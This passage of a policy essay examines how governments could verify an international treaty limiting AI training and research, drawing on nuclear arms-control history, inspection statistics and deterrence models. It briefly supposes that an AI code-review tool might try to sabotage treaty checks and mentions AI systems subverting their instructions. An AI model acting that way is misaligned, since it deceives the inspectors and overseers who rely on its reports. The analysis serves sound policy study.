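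By mid-2026 engineers had begun to build parts of the system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo Design, describes the company's pilot, which combines network devices and repeated computation on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100s, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes the results, including failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to demonstrate their device. According to Amodo Design, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools of this kind.

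Amodo Design sells engineering in this field and has a commercial reason to be optimistic, but its technical notes are cautious. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* treats fingerprints as one component that would have to work alongside repeated computation, wiping of the machines' memory, and protection against hidden channels.

Fingerprints of a data centre's outside traffic can show that everything leaving it came from declared work, but a forbidden model could still exist inside. Cankaya and colleagues mainly aim to stop anyone from getting such a model's results out through the monitored cables, and their design assumes that guards and cameras prevent other connections. To verify a ban on training, inspectors would also want sensors or devices between the chips.

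### Looking for undeclared sites

Inspections of declared sites can't detect training at a site inspectors don't know about. A very large undeclared site is hard to hide. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, and a government can use satellites to look for the power lines, construction and heat. A thousand chips need less than 1 megawatt, which is unremarkable for an industrial building.

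For smaller sites, the best evidence may come from the chip register. Inspectors would take the number of chips the factories had made, subtract those they had counted or confirmed destroyed, and investigate the difference. Suppose the factories have made 10 million H100-equivalents and the inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. If the missing 100,000 chips were all at one site and ran at 40 per cent of top speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. If the inspectors could account for 99.99 per cent, the missing 1,000 chips would need a month.

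Chips can go missing without being in a secret data centre, because owners lose track of old equipment, throw away broken chips and resell others without good records. Most of the uncertainty would probably come from chips sold before anyone kept a register. Harack and colleagues add that the best consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. An agreement covering consumer chips would apply to equipment in millions of homes, but excluding them would leave out a growing amount of computing power as algorithms improved.

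Intelligence agencies could follow up suspicious gaps, and staff at a secret site might report it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose using several layers of verification together to search for hidden chips. These methods cannot prove that no secret site exists, but they can put a rough upper limit on the size of one, which drafters should compare with the training threshold.

### The clusters that nobody monitors

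The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. To check whether this fits its training limits, take a cluster of exactly that size at 40 per cent of top speed:

16 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

It would pass 10²² FLOP, where runs begin to need approval, in about 18 days and reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins, in about five years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, a week and two years, mainly because they assume 8-bit arithmetic.

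On either assumption, the exemption fits the ban fairly well. Few developers would spend years on a run that a large company could finish in days, and the chips and methods would be out of date before it ended. But the exemption does not fit the approval rule. In a year, the same cluster could perform 2 × 10²³ operations without inspection, twenty times the level that requires approval. For these runs, the agreement would depend on developers' honesty, reports from staff, and intelligence gathering. For monitoring to enforce the approval threshold, drafters would have to include much smaller clusters or raise the threshold to what an exempt cluster could do.

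The calculation also treats each cluster separately. Five of them working together without loss of efficiency would reach 10²⁴ in one year instead of five. The losses could be large because connections between distant sites are slow, but Harack and colleagues assume that developers will overcome most of them. If they are right, inspectors need to know how many exempt clusters exist and who owns them, even if they never monitor what the clusters do. The six layers would not provide this information as they stand, because Baker and colleagues designed them for thousands of chips.

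Better algorithms would make the exemption less safe even if every cluster worked alone. If the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, then two years after the treaty begins an exempt cluster could train, in 18 days, a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. If it falls threefold a year, a cluster could do this after a little over four years. Governments could respond by lowering the ban's threshold to 10²² FLOP. But for an exempt cluster to still need five years to reach the threshold, they would also have to cut the exemption a hundredfold, from 16 H100s to about a sixth of one, roughly the power of a high-end gaming card.

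## Verifying limits on AI research

As AI methods improve, governments could keep shrinking the exemption for small clusters, but eventually they would be inspecting home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such inspections are possible and think they would be wrong anyway. This is one reason their draft also restricts research.

They worry that a single invention could suddenly reduce the computation needed, on top of the steady yearly fall. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold, which is roughly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. An approach outside present machine learning might need so little computation that a limit on training runs would never affect it.

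AI research is harder to observe than training. A large training run uses a building full of chips, while a new method may start as a few lines of code that one person tests overnight. The negotiators of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left laboratory work unrestricted for a similar reason. Inspectors would need evidence from people, documents and code, as well as from machines, to verify a ban on research.

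### What the drafts would restrict

The draft agreement restricts research only if it would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or make the agreement harder to verify. The restrictions cover research into much better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose models, ways to train them outside monitored facilities, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal.

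The treaty draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is broader. Its Article VIII covers any improvement in the methods for creating frontier models that would make AI more capable or efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Under Article II, these methods include network designs, training algorithms and data selection. They don't include prompting, because a better prompt doesn't change the model's parameters.

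In both drafts, an international office would decide which restricted research may continue under monitoring and which is banned. The office could revise these decisions as methods changed.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify compliance with such a ban. Scher, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, deliberately does not specify which research a ban should cover. His analysis can therefore apply to many possible agreements, but it can't establish how well some of the methods would work. For example, software that monitors chips could fairly easily enforce a ban on all new training, but would be poorly suited to picking out a few forbidden experiments among many permitted ones.

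### How much computation a new idea needs

If new methods needed thousands of chips to develop, the monitoring described in the previous section would catch most forbidden research. To test whether they do, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in the main training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computation in the original paper's experiments and recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

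Researchers developed about half of the 36 innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A cap on total computation at the level used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would also have ruled out only about half. Nine needed almost no computation. Some of these nine were faster ways to do the same mathematics, although testing them at scale could still take many chips for a short time.

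The original experiments on the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An exempt cluster of 16 H100s, working at 40 per cent of top speed, could repeat them in

4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 6,300 seconds,

or less than two hours. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of even half that size in the world.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training methods, and anything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. Except for post-training methods, these omissions probably make research seem to need less computation than it does. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully, so they might need less computation than the published experiments used. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the amount used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued,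 the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors with a good chip register would be much more likely to notice 1,000 missing chips than eight.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives more hope for slowing research by limiting computation. It compared small Transformers with small LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 implies a 352-fold advantage, though this goes far beyond the sizes tested.

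That change and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data together account for 88 per cent of the progress the paper could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both matter more in larger runs. Such inventions can look modest in small experiments, so the paper suggests that a limit on computation would make them harder to recognise as well as harder to exploit.

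The two papers point to different conclusions because Barnett measured how much compute it takes to try an idea for the first time, while the other team measured the scale at which the idea helps most. Both papers cover the Transformer. Its inventors used one machine with less than a tenth of an H100's speed, but most of the benefit came in far larger runs. A secret team could probably invent something similar on an exempt cluster. To learn how good it was and get the full benefit, the team would need a large run, which inspectors are more likely to detect.

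*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version of this idea, a model in which better algorithms raise capabilities only while a developer has enough training computation to use them. A drafter shouldn't assume that real progress depends so heavily on computation. Even the eightfold advantage in small runs was useful, and the experiments covered no innovations after 2023, so they missed the recent growth of reinforcement learning.

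### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with hidden data centres and excellent security. An established company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, has the skill to break the ban but generally obeys the law. Academics or small groups might continue the research out of conviction, though they would probably make slow progress unless they found a new approach. He sorts 28 possible mechanisms into four groups.

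| Group | Mechanisms | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, searches | A small team leaves few traces |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, code review, registered plans | Covers only organisations that inspectors know |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, screening of model use | Misses hidden chips |
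| Non-proliferation | 3 | Keeping capable models and methods from spreading | Can't undo a leak |

Scher relies first on whistleblowers to detect covert projects. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement would add anonymous reporting channels, cancel any contract that forbids an employee to report a violation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The rewards would need a different source of money, such as a fund that members set up in advance, because a government running a secret project pays no fine.

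Resident auditors would work full time inside organisations with the skill to do forbidden research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. One recent exercise suggests that an auditor at an AI company would face more ambiguous evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on performance, staffing and computing.

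METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Treaty auditors could report in confidence to an international body, so redaction would matter less. They would still have to interpret the evidence, and they would need more access than METR, which could not freely examine internal systems or unreleased models.

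Automated code review would intrude less. An AI program would read an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell inspectors only about suspected violations, such as a new training algorithm. Inspectors would need proof that the organisation had submitted everything. They would also have to trust the program, which might be tricked or might try to sabotage the check.

Organisations could also be required to register their research plans before starting work. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidents. It would also leave violators with fewer excuses, because forbidden research could happen only if reviewers misjudged a plan or somebody bypassed them. Reviewers would have to predict what an experiment will lead to, as under the American rules on risky biology.

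For declared chips, the most promising mechanism is to review the methods used in each monitored training run. A covert team that develops a better algorithm on hidden chips will want to use it on a large cluster, but most large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors, or a program working for them, would compare the code for each run with known methods and investigate anything new. If the largest gains appear only at scale, this review would happen when the algorithm could first produce them. The review fails if a government has enough hidden chips to do the large run in secret too.

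Non-proliferation aims to prevent AI that can do AI research from being built or spreading. Scher suggests a possible rule that would limit computer code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors might be able to check the data, but no test can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

Keeping track of the researchers themselves may be feasible, because few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, while about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Scher guesses that a credible criminal ban would cut the effort devoted to frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold yearly fall in the computation needed would become, at 10 per cent of the effort,

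10^0.1 ≈ 1.26-fold a year,

and a tenfold fall would take ten years instead of one. The proportion is an assumption, and probably an optimistic one. A field that loses nine-tenths of its researchers may keep more than a tenth of its discoveries, especially if machines do much of the work.

### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and whistleblowers are useful because AI research needs people, but it needs fewer each year. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to *What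 if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

People still do the most important parts of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company's new automated "research intern" could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people chose the priorities and judged the results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November, OpenAI's agents could finish 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference.

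Agents have done worse at invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked them to match a training technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and their best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. This early result covers a single technique, but it suggests that a covert project would still benefit from talented people.

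With AI agents, a secret project would need fewer people. At OpenAI's ratio, a hidden team of 20 could direct 114 workdays of agent effort every day, and only those 20 people could report it. If agents become able to do the whole job, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. This is why Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem. It is another reason to act before such models exist, while inspectors can still look for people as well as chips.

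Automating research helps inspectors in one respect, because they could record everything an AI agent does on monitored chips. Few people would accept that level of monitoring for a human researcher. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that developers design agents to refuse any instruction that would breach a treaty. This could stop an established company from breaking the rules by accident, but it would not constrain a covert project that used an agent without the safeguard.

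*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes collecting figures on how researchers spend their time, how research spending divides between labour and capital, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. It focuses on the risk that automation could increase the need for oversight faster than companies can provide it. An inspector could use the same figures to notice a sudden change in a company's research without learning its methods.

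### Freedom, surveillance and safety research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their draft would forbid anyone to fund, conduct, teach or publish prohibited research, which goes much further than the American funding ban in biology. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

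American courts might not allow the limits on publication. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated the right to free speech.

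Such limits can also fail. Until 1996 the United States controlled the export of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, but programmers printed the algorithms in books and gave encryption software away online. Many AI advances are similarly compact, and Scher concedes that small pieces of knowledge are hard to secure.

The line between safety research and forbidden research is also unclear. Training a model on human ratings, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful. OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. The broad wording of the book's draft could cover a safety technique that also made models more capable. Restricting such a technique would be self-defeating, because both drafts are meant to give safety research time to catch up. The international office could allow such work under monitoring, and would have to answer researchers' questions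 about where the line is under both drafts. Without quick answers, many researchers would avoid the subject.

The surveillance could reach well beyond a few laboratories. Article IX of the book's draft would permit inspectors to monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones. The draft agreement mentions only their employment. Scher's list adds monitoring software on work computers, secure offices without personal phones, and lie detectors, whose reliability for screening has not been established. Monitoring the use of AI models would affect far more people, because software would have to read ordinary users' prompts.

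Scher suggests limiting the intrusion with automated tools that protect privacy by default and involve a human reviewer only when necessary. A researcher's own government could supervise interviews, and an international judge accepted by the host country could approve searches. Governments could also rely more on incentives. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. An AI treaty could do the same for researchers whose jobs it abolished.

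Scher warns that bad actors could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He and his colleagues had argued in 2025 that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They proposed international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but for anyone else the new powers have a definite drawback and a doubtful benefit.

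International control would also do little to protect citizens whose own government abused the system, since each country would run its own enforcement agency and set its own penalties. A treaty could reduce this danger by starting with whistleblower protection and reviews of the methods used in large training runs. Scher ranks both among the most useful mechanisms, and neither requires a government to monitor individual researchers.

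## Deciding how much verification is enough

No combination of sensors, auditors and informants would catch every violation of a limit on AI training or research. Governments therefore have to decide how large a breach must be to matter, how soon inspectors must find it, and how much doubt they will accept. Engineers can estimate what a scheme would detect, but it is a political decision whether that is enough. In 1963, disagreement over how much verification was enough helped prevent a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

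### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing such a ban since 1958, and underground tests were the main obstacle. Seismometers could detect and locate a significant underground explosion, but they also detected many shallow earthquakes. President Kennedy explained that seismic evidence alone was often not enough to tell the two apart, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site.

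Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, in August 1960 they offered three inspections a year, when the United States wanted 20. They withdrew the offer in 1961. In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev agreed to inspections again, but only two or three a year. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven.

In *Proving the Negative*, an article on the lessons of arms control for designing AI limits, Daley (2026) argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. American records mostly support this, though officials did use statistics. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), CIA director John McCone recorded a conversation with William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency. Foster expected 40 or 50 suspicious events a year in the Soviet Union and thought intelligence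 might explain as many as half of them. Official policy was still to ask for ten inspections, but he would have accepted six. His staff believed that the Soviet Union could probably hide one or a few small tests, but not a meaningful series.

A rough calculation shows why a series mattered. Suppose that 25 events a year remain unexplained and that inspectors choose among them at random. If one event is a secret test, three inspections have a 12 per cent chance of reaching it and seven have a 28 per cent chance. McCone noted that a proposed fusion bomb would need six or eight tests to become even a weapon of limited effectiveness. If six of the 25 events are tests, the chance of visiting at least one is

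1 − (19 × 18 × 17) ÷ (25 × 24 × 23) ≈ 58 per cent

with three inspections, and about 90 per cent with seven. The four extra visits would therefore have made a real difference against a weapons programme, though neither number was much protection against a single test.

These figures assume that inspectors who visit the right event always find proof. At a White House meeting on 18 February, General Maxwell Taylor questioned whether they could find the spot and reach a conclusion, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought six, or eight to ten, inspections would make a significant test sufficiently risky. McCone disagreed because he believed careful planning would let the Soviet Union complete a useful series of tests undetected.

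The statistics did not settle the argument. In *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, Smith complained that experts at the arms control agency were playing down the need for thorough detection by citing odds they found acceptable, but the same kind of reasoning led him to conclude that the proposed system was unsound. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963), the agency wanted only enough inspections to be a "reasonable deterrent", a much lower standard than certainty.

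In April the United States and Britain tried a different compromise. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from that month, described an offer to spread about 30 inspections over seven years. That averaged just over four a year, but a fixed total might have let inspectors save visits for suspicious periods. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 15 July Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that he would permit no inspections. He compared American promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon.

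The negotiators then needed only ten days to agree on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where neither side needed inspectors. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, credit it with greatly reducing radioactive fallout. But the nuclear powers kept testing underground for three more decades. Kennedy had promised a vigorous underground programme to win his military chiefs' support, and with the most visible tests gone, the public put less pressure on governments to ban the rest.

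Similarly, governments could agree sooner on an AI treaty that covered only large training runs, but developers would move more of their work to small clusters, algorithms and heavier use of existing models.

### How nuclear inspectors set their targets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. It starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are not the smallest masses that can sustain a chain reaction.

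The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA combined these estimates with goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
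| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency allowed longer goals for a state once it had concluded that the state had no undeclared nuclear activities.

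Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they check samples. Under the 2001 rules, they planned their samples to have either a 90 or a 20 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the assurance required. They usually kept the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent or less.

These targets allow for a good deal of doubt. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection might have bomb parts about three weeks before the one-month goal expired. Inspectors also miss some of their targets. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2017), in 2000 they fully met the quantity goal at 88 per cent of the 276 facilities with material directly usable in weapons, and the timeliness goals at 85 per cent.

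The quantities are partly political too. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Its members already underfund it, so this seemingly technical change would start a budget dispute.

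A more serious gap, as Iraq showed, is that an inspectorate can meet every target for declared material and still know little about what a state has not declared. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) describes how inspectors learned after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly close to the sites they were already inspecting.

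### Equivalent targets for AI

The closest equivalent to a significant quantity for AI would be the number of missing chips that could finish a forbidden training run before the next check. For H100s working at 40 per cent of their top speed, the number depends on the size of the run and the time between checks:

| Time between checks | Chips needed for 10²⁴ FLOP | Chips needed for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
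| 1 month | 970 | 9,700 |
| 3 months | 325 | 3,250 |
| 1 year | 80 | 800 |

Inspectors who take stock every month can thus tolerate about twelve times as many missing chips as inspectors who do it once a year.

Governments could make the inspectors' task easier by requiring them to reliably catch only breaches well above the legal limit. For example, they could keep the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but design inspections to find runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would let them tolerate ten times as many missing chips. This compromise gives up the margin of safety, so anyone who thinks the danger might begin just above the limit should reject it.

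The AI figures would also need constant revision. The IAEA's main quantities have stayed the same since its first glossary in 1980 because the physics of plutonium does not change. But if the computation needed for a given AI capability falls tenfold each year, a target of 970 missing chips would drop to 97 after a year.

Timeliness is a harder problem. A state that diverts plutonium still has to turn it into bomb parts, which gives inspectors time to act. With AI, the equivalent window is the training run itself. Once it ends, the developer has a model that people can copy and use within hours. Inspectors who discover the run afterwards can help governments punish it, but they can't prevent the model from being built.

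The detection goal therefore has to depend on the size of the site. Monthly evidence might be enough for a thousand hidden chips, but a declared site with 100,000 chips needs continuous monitoring because it could easily finish a forbidden run between visits.

Foster's reasoning about a series of tests does not transfer easily to AI either. He could tolerate one undetected explosion because a new weapon needed several, but an AI system might need only one successful training run. Developers normally carry out many smaller experiments first, though, and some large runs fail, so inspectors would have more chances to detect a violation. They would probably have fewer with a government whose laboratories gained their experience before the treaty.

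### Proving compliance without exposing secrets

Governments could improve the odds of detecting cheating by giving inspectors more access, but inspectors who check a base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk explains why rivals sign so few agreements even though arming is expensive for both. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, they say, because a state could always prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

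In their model, one state monitors another that might secretly arm. The arming state will comply if its chance of exposure is high enough compared with its temptation to cheat. Leaving out a discount for future benefits, the condition is

λ + τ(1 − λ) ≥ (λG − k) ÷ S.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded. *G* is the gain from success, *k* is the cost of trying, and *S* is the benefit of the agreement that a cheater would lose. Suppose λ is 10 per cent, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. To deter cheating, monitoring needs a 22 per cent chance of detecting it if success is worth 40, and a 78 per cent chance if success is worth 90.

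That is the minimum level of openness. Above some maximum, the monitoring state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to honour the agreement. No agreement is possible if the minimum exceeds the maximum. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspections revealed only compliance, the two states could always find an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat.

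Iraq after 1991 is their clearest case of a severe conflict between the two requirements. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use the information to overthrow it. The inspections never gave the United States enough confidence that the programmes had stopped, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, by contrast, the naval powers could agree to limit their largest warships because spies could count them without inspections.

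Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be milder for a ban on producing nuclear material than for a ban on turning the material into weapons. Production needs a few large plants, while weapons work could be hidden at many military bases. Limits on AI training resemble the ban on production, and limits on AI research resemble the ban on weapons work. But even training is not an easy case, because a large data centre may also hold a company's models, its customers' data and military projects.

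Daley argues that AI can make the conflict between assurance and secrecy self-reinforcing: "an improvement in one can worsen another." He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. More access would give each government more assurance but expose more valuable information. Limiting access would protect that information but leave more doubt, which domestic opponents could use to demand more access. Better AI analysis would not end this cycle, because a program that finds more violations in monitoring data can also infer more secrets from it. For example, power records that reveal a training run might also show when a rival's data centre was busiest.

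The argument identifies a real danger, but it does not show that every improvement makes things worse. Daley himself mentions one possible way out, chips that can prove cryptographically how they have been used without disclosing training details. The system of fingerprints and joint facilities described earlier has a similar aim, since inspectors would learn only whether a computation passed. Such methods would raise the chance of detection without exposing much else, and Coe and Vaynman expect agreement to be easiest under those conditions.

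Privacy-preserving methods, however, work only on chips that inspectors already know about. Searching for a secret site may require people to enter a sensitive building. Inspectors also learn very little from a failed check, so they will want to see more. A government that has accepted a simple pass-or-fail check should therefore agree in advance on what happens after a fail.

Even the best technical design cannot create a common interest. Daley's agreement would mainly give each side warning of the other's progress, and he accepts that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to give its rival that warning. But Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign agreements, sometimes with very intrusive verification.

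### Who can start an inspection

A right of inspection is of little use if nobody uses it. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state, though it should first try to resolve the matter by consultation. No government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, despite repeated chemical attacks in Syria. Investigators established the use of chemical weapons there through special arrangements instead.

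*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the April 2018 attack on Douma, instead of launching airstrikes a week later. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged the convention's members to set a precedent for using the procedure.

The reluctance is partly political. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that governments tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as a patron. A request is a public accusation, so it could damage the accuser's relations with both the suspected state and its patron. The accuser may also have to reveal its evidence, which could help the violator hide its work better. If the inspectors then found nothing,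 the accused state would look innocent even if it was guilty.

Random inspections need no accuser, but they find little when violations are rare. Suppose that a treaty covers 200 data centres and one of them is in breach. If inspectors always recognise a breach when they visit, their chance of finding it is the number of visits divided by 200:

| Random inspections | Chance of finding the breach |
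|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% |
| 7 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 10% |

Inspectors would have to visit 40 sites to reach the IAEA's "low" detection level of 20 per cent, and 180 to reach its "high" level of 90 per cent. Deterrence doesn't require certain detection, but seven visits would add little deterrence. With the numbers used above for Coe and Vaynman's model, an unmonitored state would cheat if success were worth more than 20, and the 3.5 per cent chance of detection from seven visits would raise that threshold only to about 23.

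Information about where to look makes a much larger difference. If other evidence narrowed the 200 sites to 20 that included the violator, seven visits would have a 35 per cent chance of finding it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, therefore propose a new international organisation with three layers of verification. The main layer would be continuous monitoring of data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and of information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when a member asked or the data looked unusual. Finally, certain anomalies in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to accuse another.

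The proposal's design is based partly on a database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In that database, permanent international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. This shows what negotiators chose, but not how well it worked. The proposal also presents no close precedent for the triggers. The organisation would have to hire people who could tell an unusual training run from a forbidden one. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 or more.

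An automatic trigger will also accuse many innocent developers. Suppose that a monitor checks 1,000 training runs, of which one is a violation. It catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of lawful runs:

- expected violations flagged: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- expected lawful runs flagged: 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20

The probability that a flagged run is a violation is therefore only

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 20) ≈ 4 per cent.

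Most of the monitor's alarms are false because violations are rare, not because the monitor is bad. If each alarm led to a full inspection, inspectors would expose the secrets of about 20 lawful projects to look for one unlawful project. Governments would soon want to weaken the trigger or ignore it.

Before visiting a site, inspectors could make a less intrusive second check by asking the developer for an explanation and rerunning part of the computation in a secure facility. They would visit only if the run failed again. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would leave on average about 0.4 false alarms and 0.81 real violations, so about 67 per cent of runs that failed both checks would be violations.

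But the two checks together would catch 81 per cent of violations instead of 90. A government that fears a single forbidden run may prefer 20 inspections of innocent developers to that loss, while a government with many companies to protect may prefer the second check. They could reduce the conflict by agreeing to immediate visits for the largest suspected runs and a second check for the rest. A developer should not benefit from refusing the second check. The IAEA already lists denial of access among its possible anomalies, and an AI inspectorate could treat a refusal as grounds for a visit.

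## Securing agreement and responding to breaches

Inspectors can report that a country has refused a visit or failed a check, but governments have to decide how to respond. They also have to want a treaty. For AI, this depends mainly on the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers and would each suspect the other of using a halt to get ahead.

### When restraint pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) treats the race as a choice that two countries make at the same time. Each can develop AGI carefully, or accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. The country that gets there first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff *B*. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to win, and *x* is the chance that its careful rival wins anyway. If either accelerates, both suffer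 a harm *c*, which stands for misuse, war between great powers and loss of control.

Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20 per cent. If both governments think the technology is fairly safe, *c* might be 1. The payoffs, with the American one first, are then:

| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
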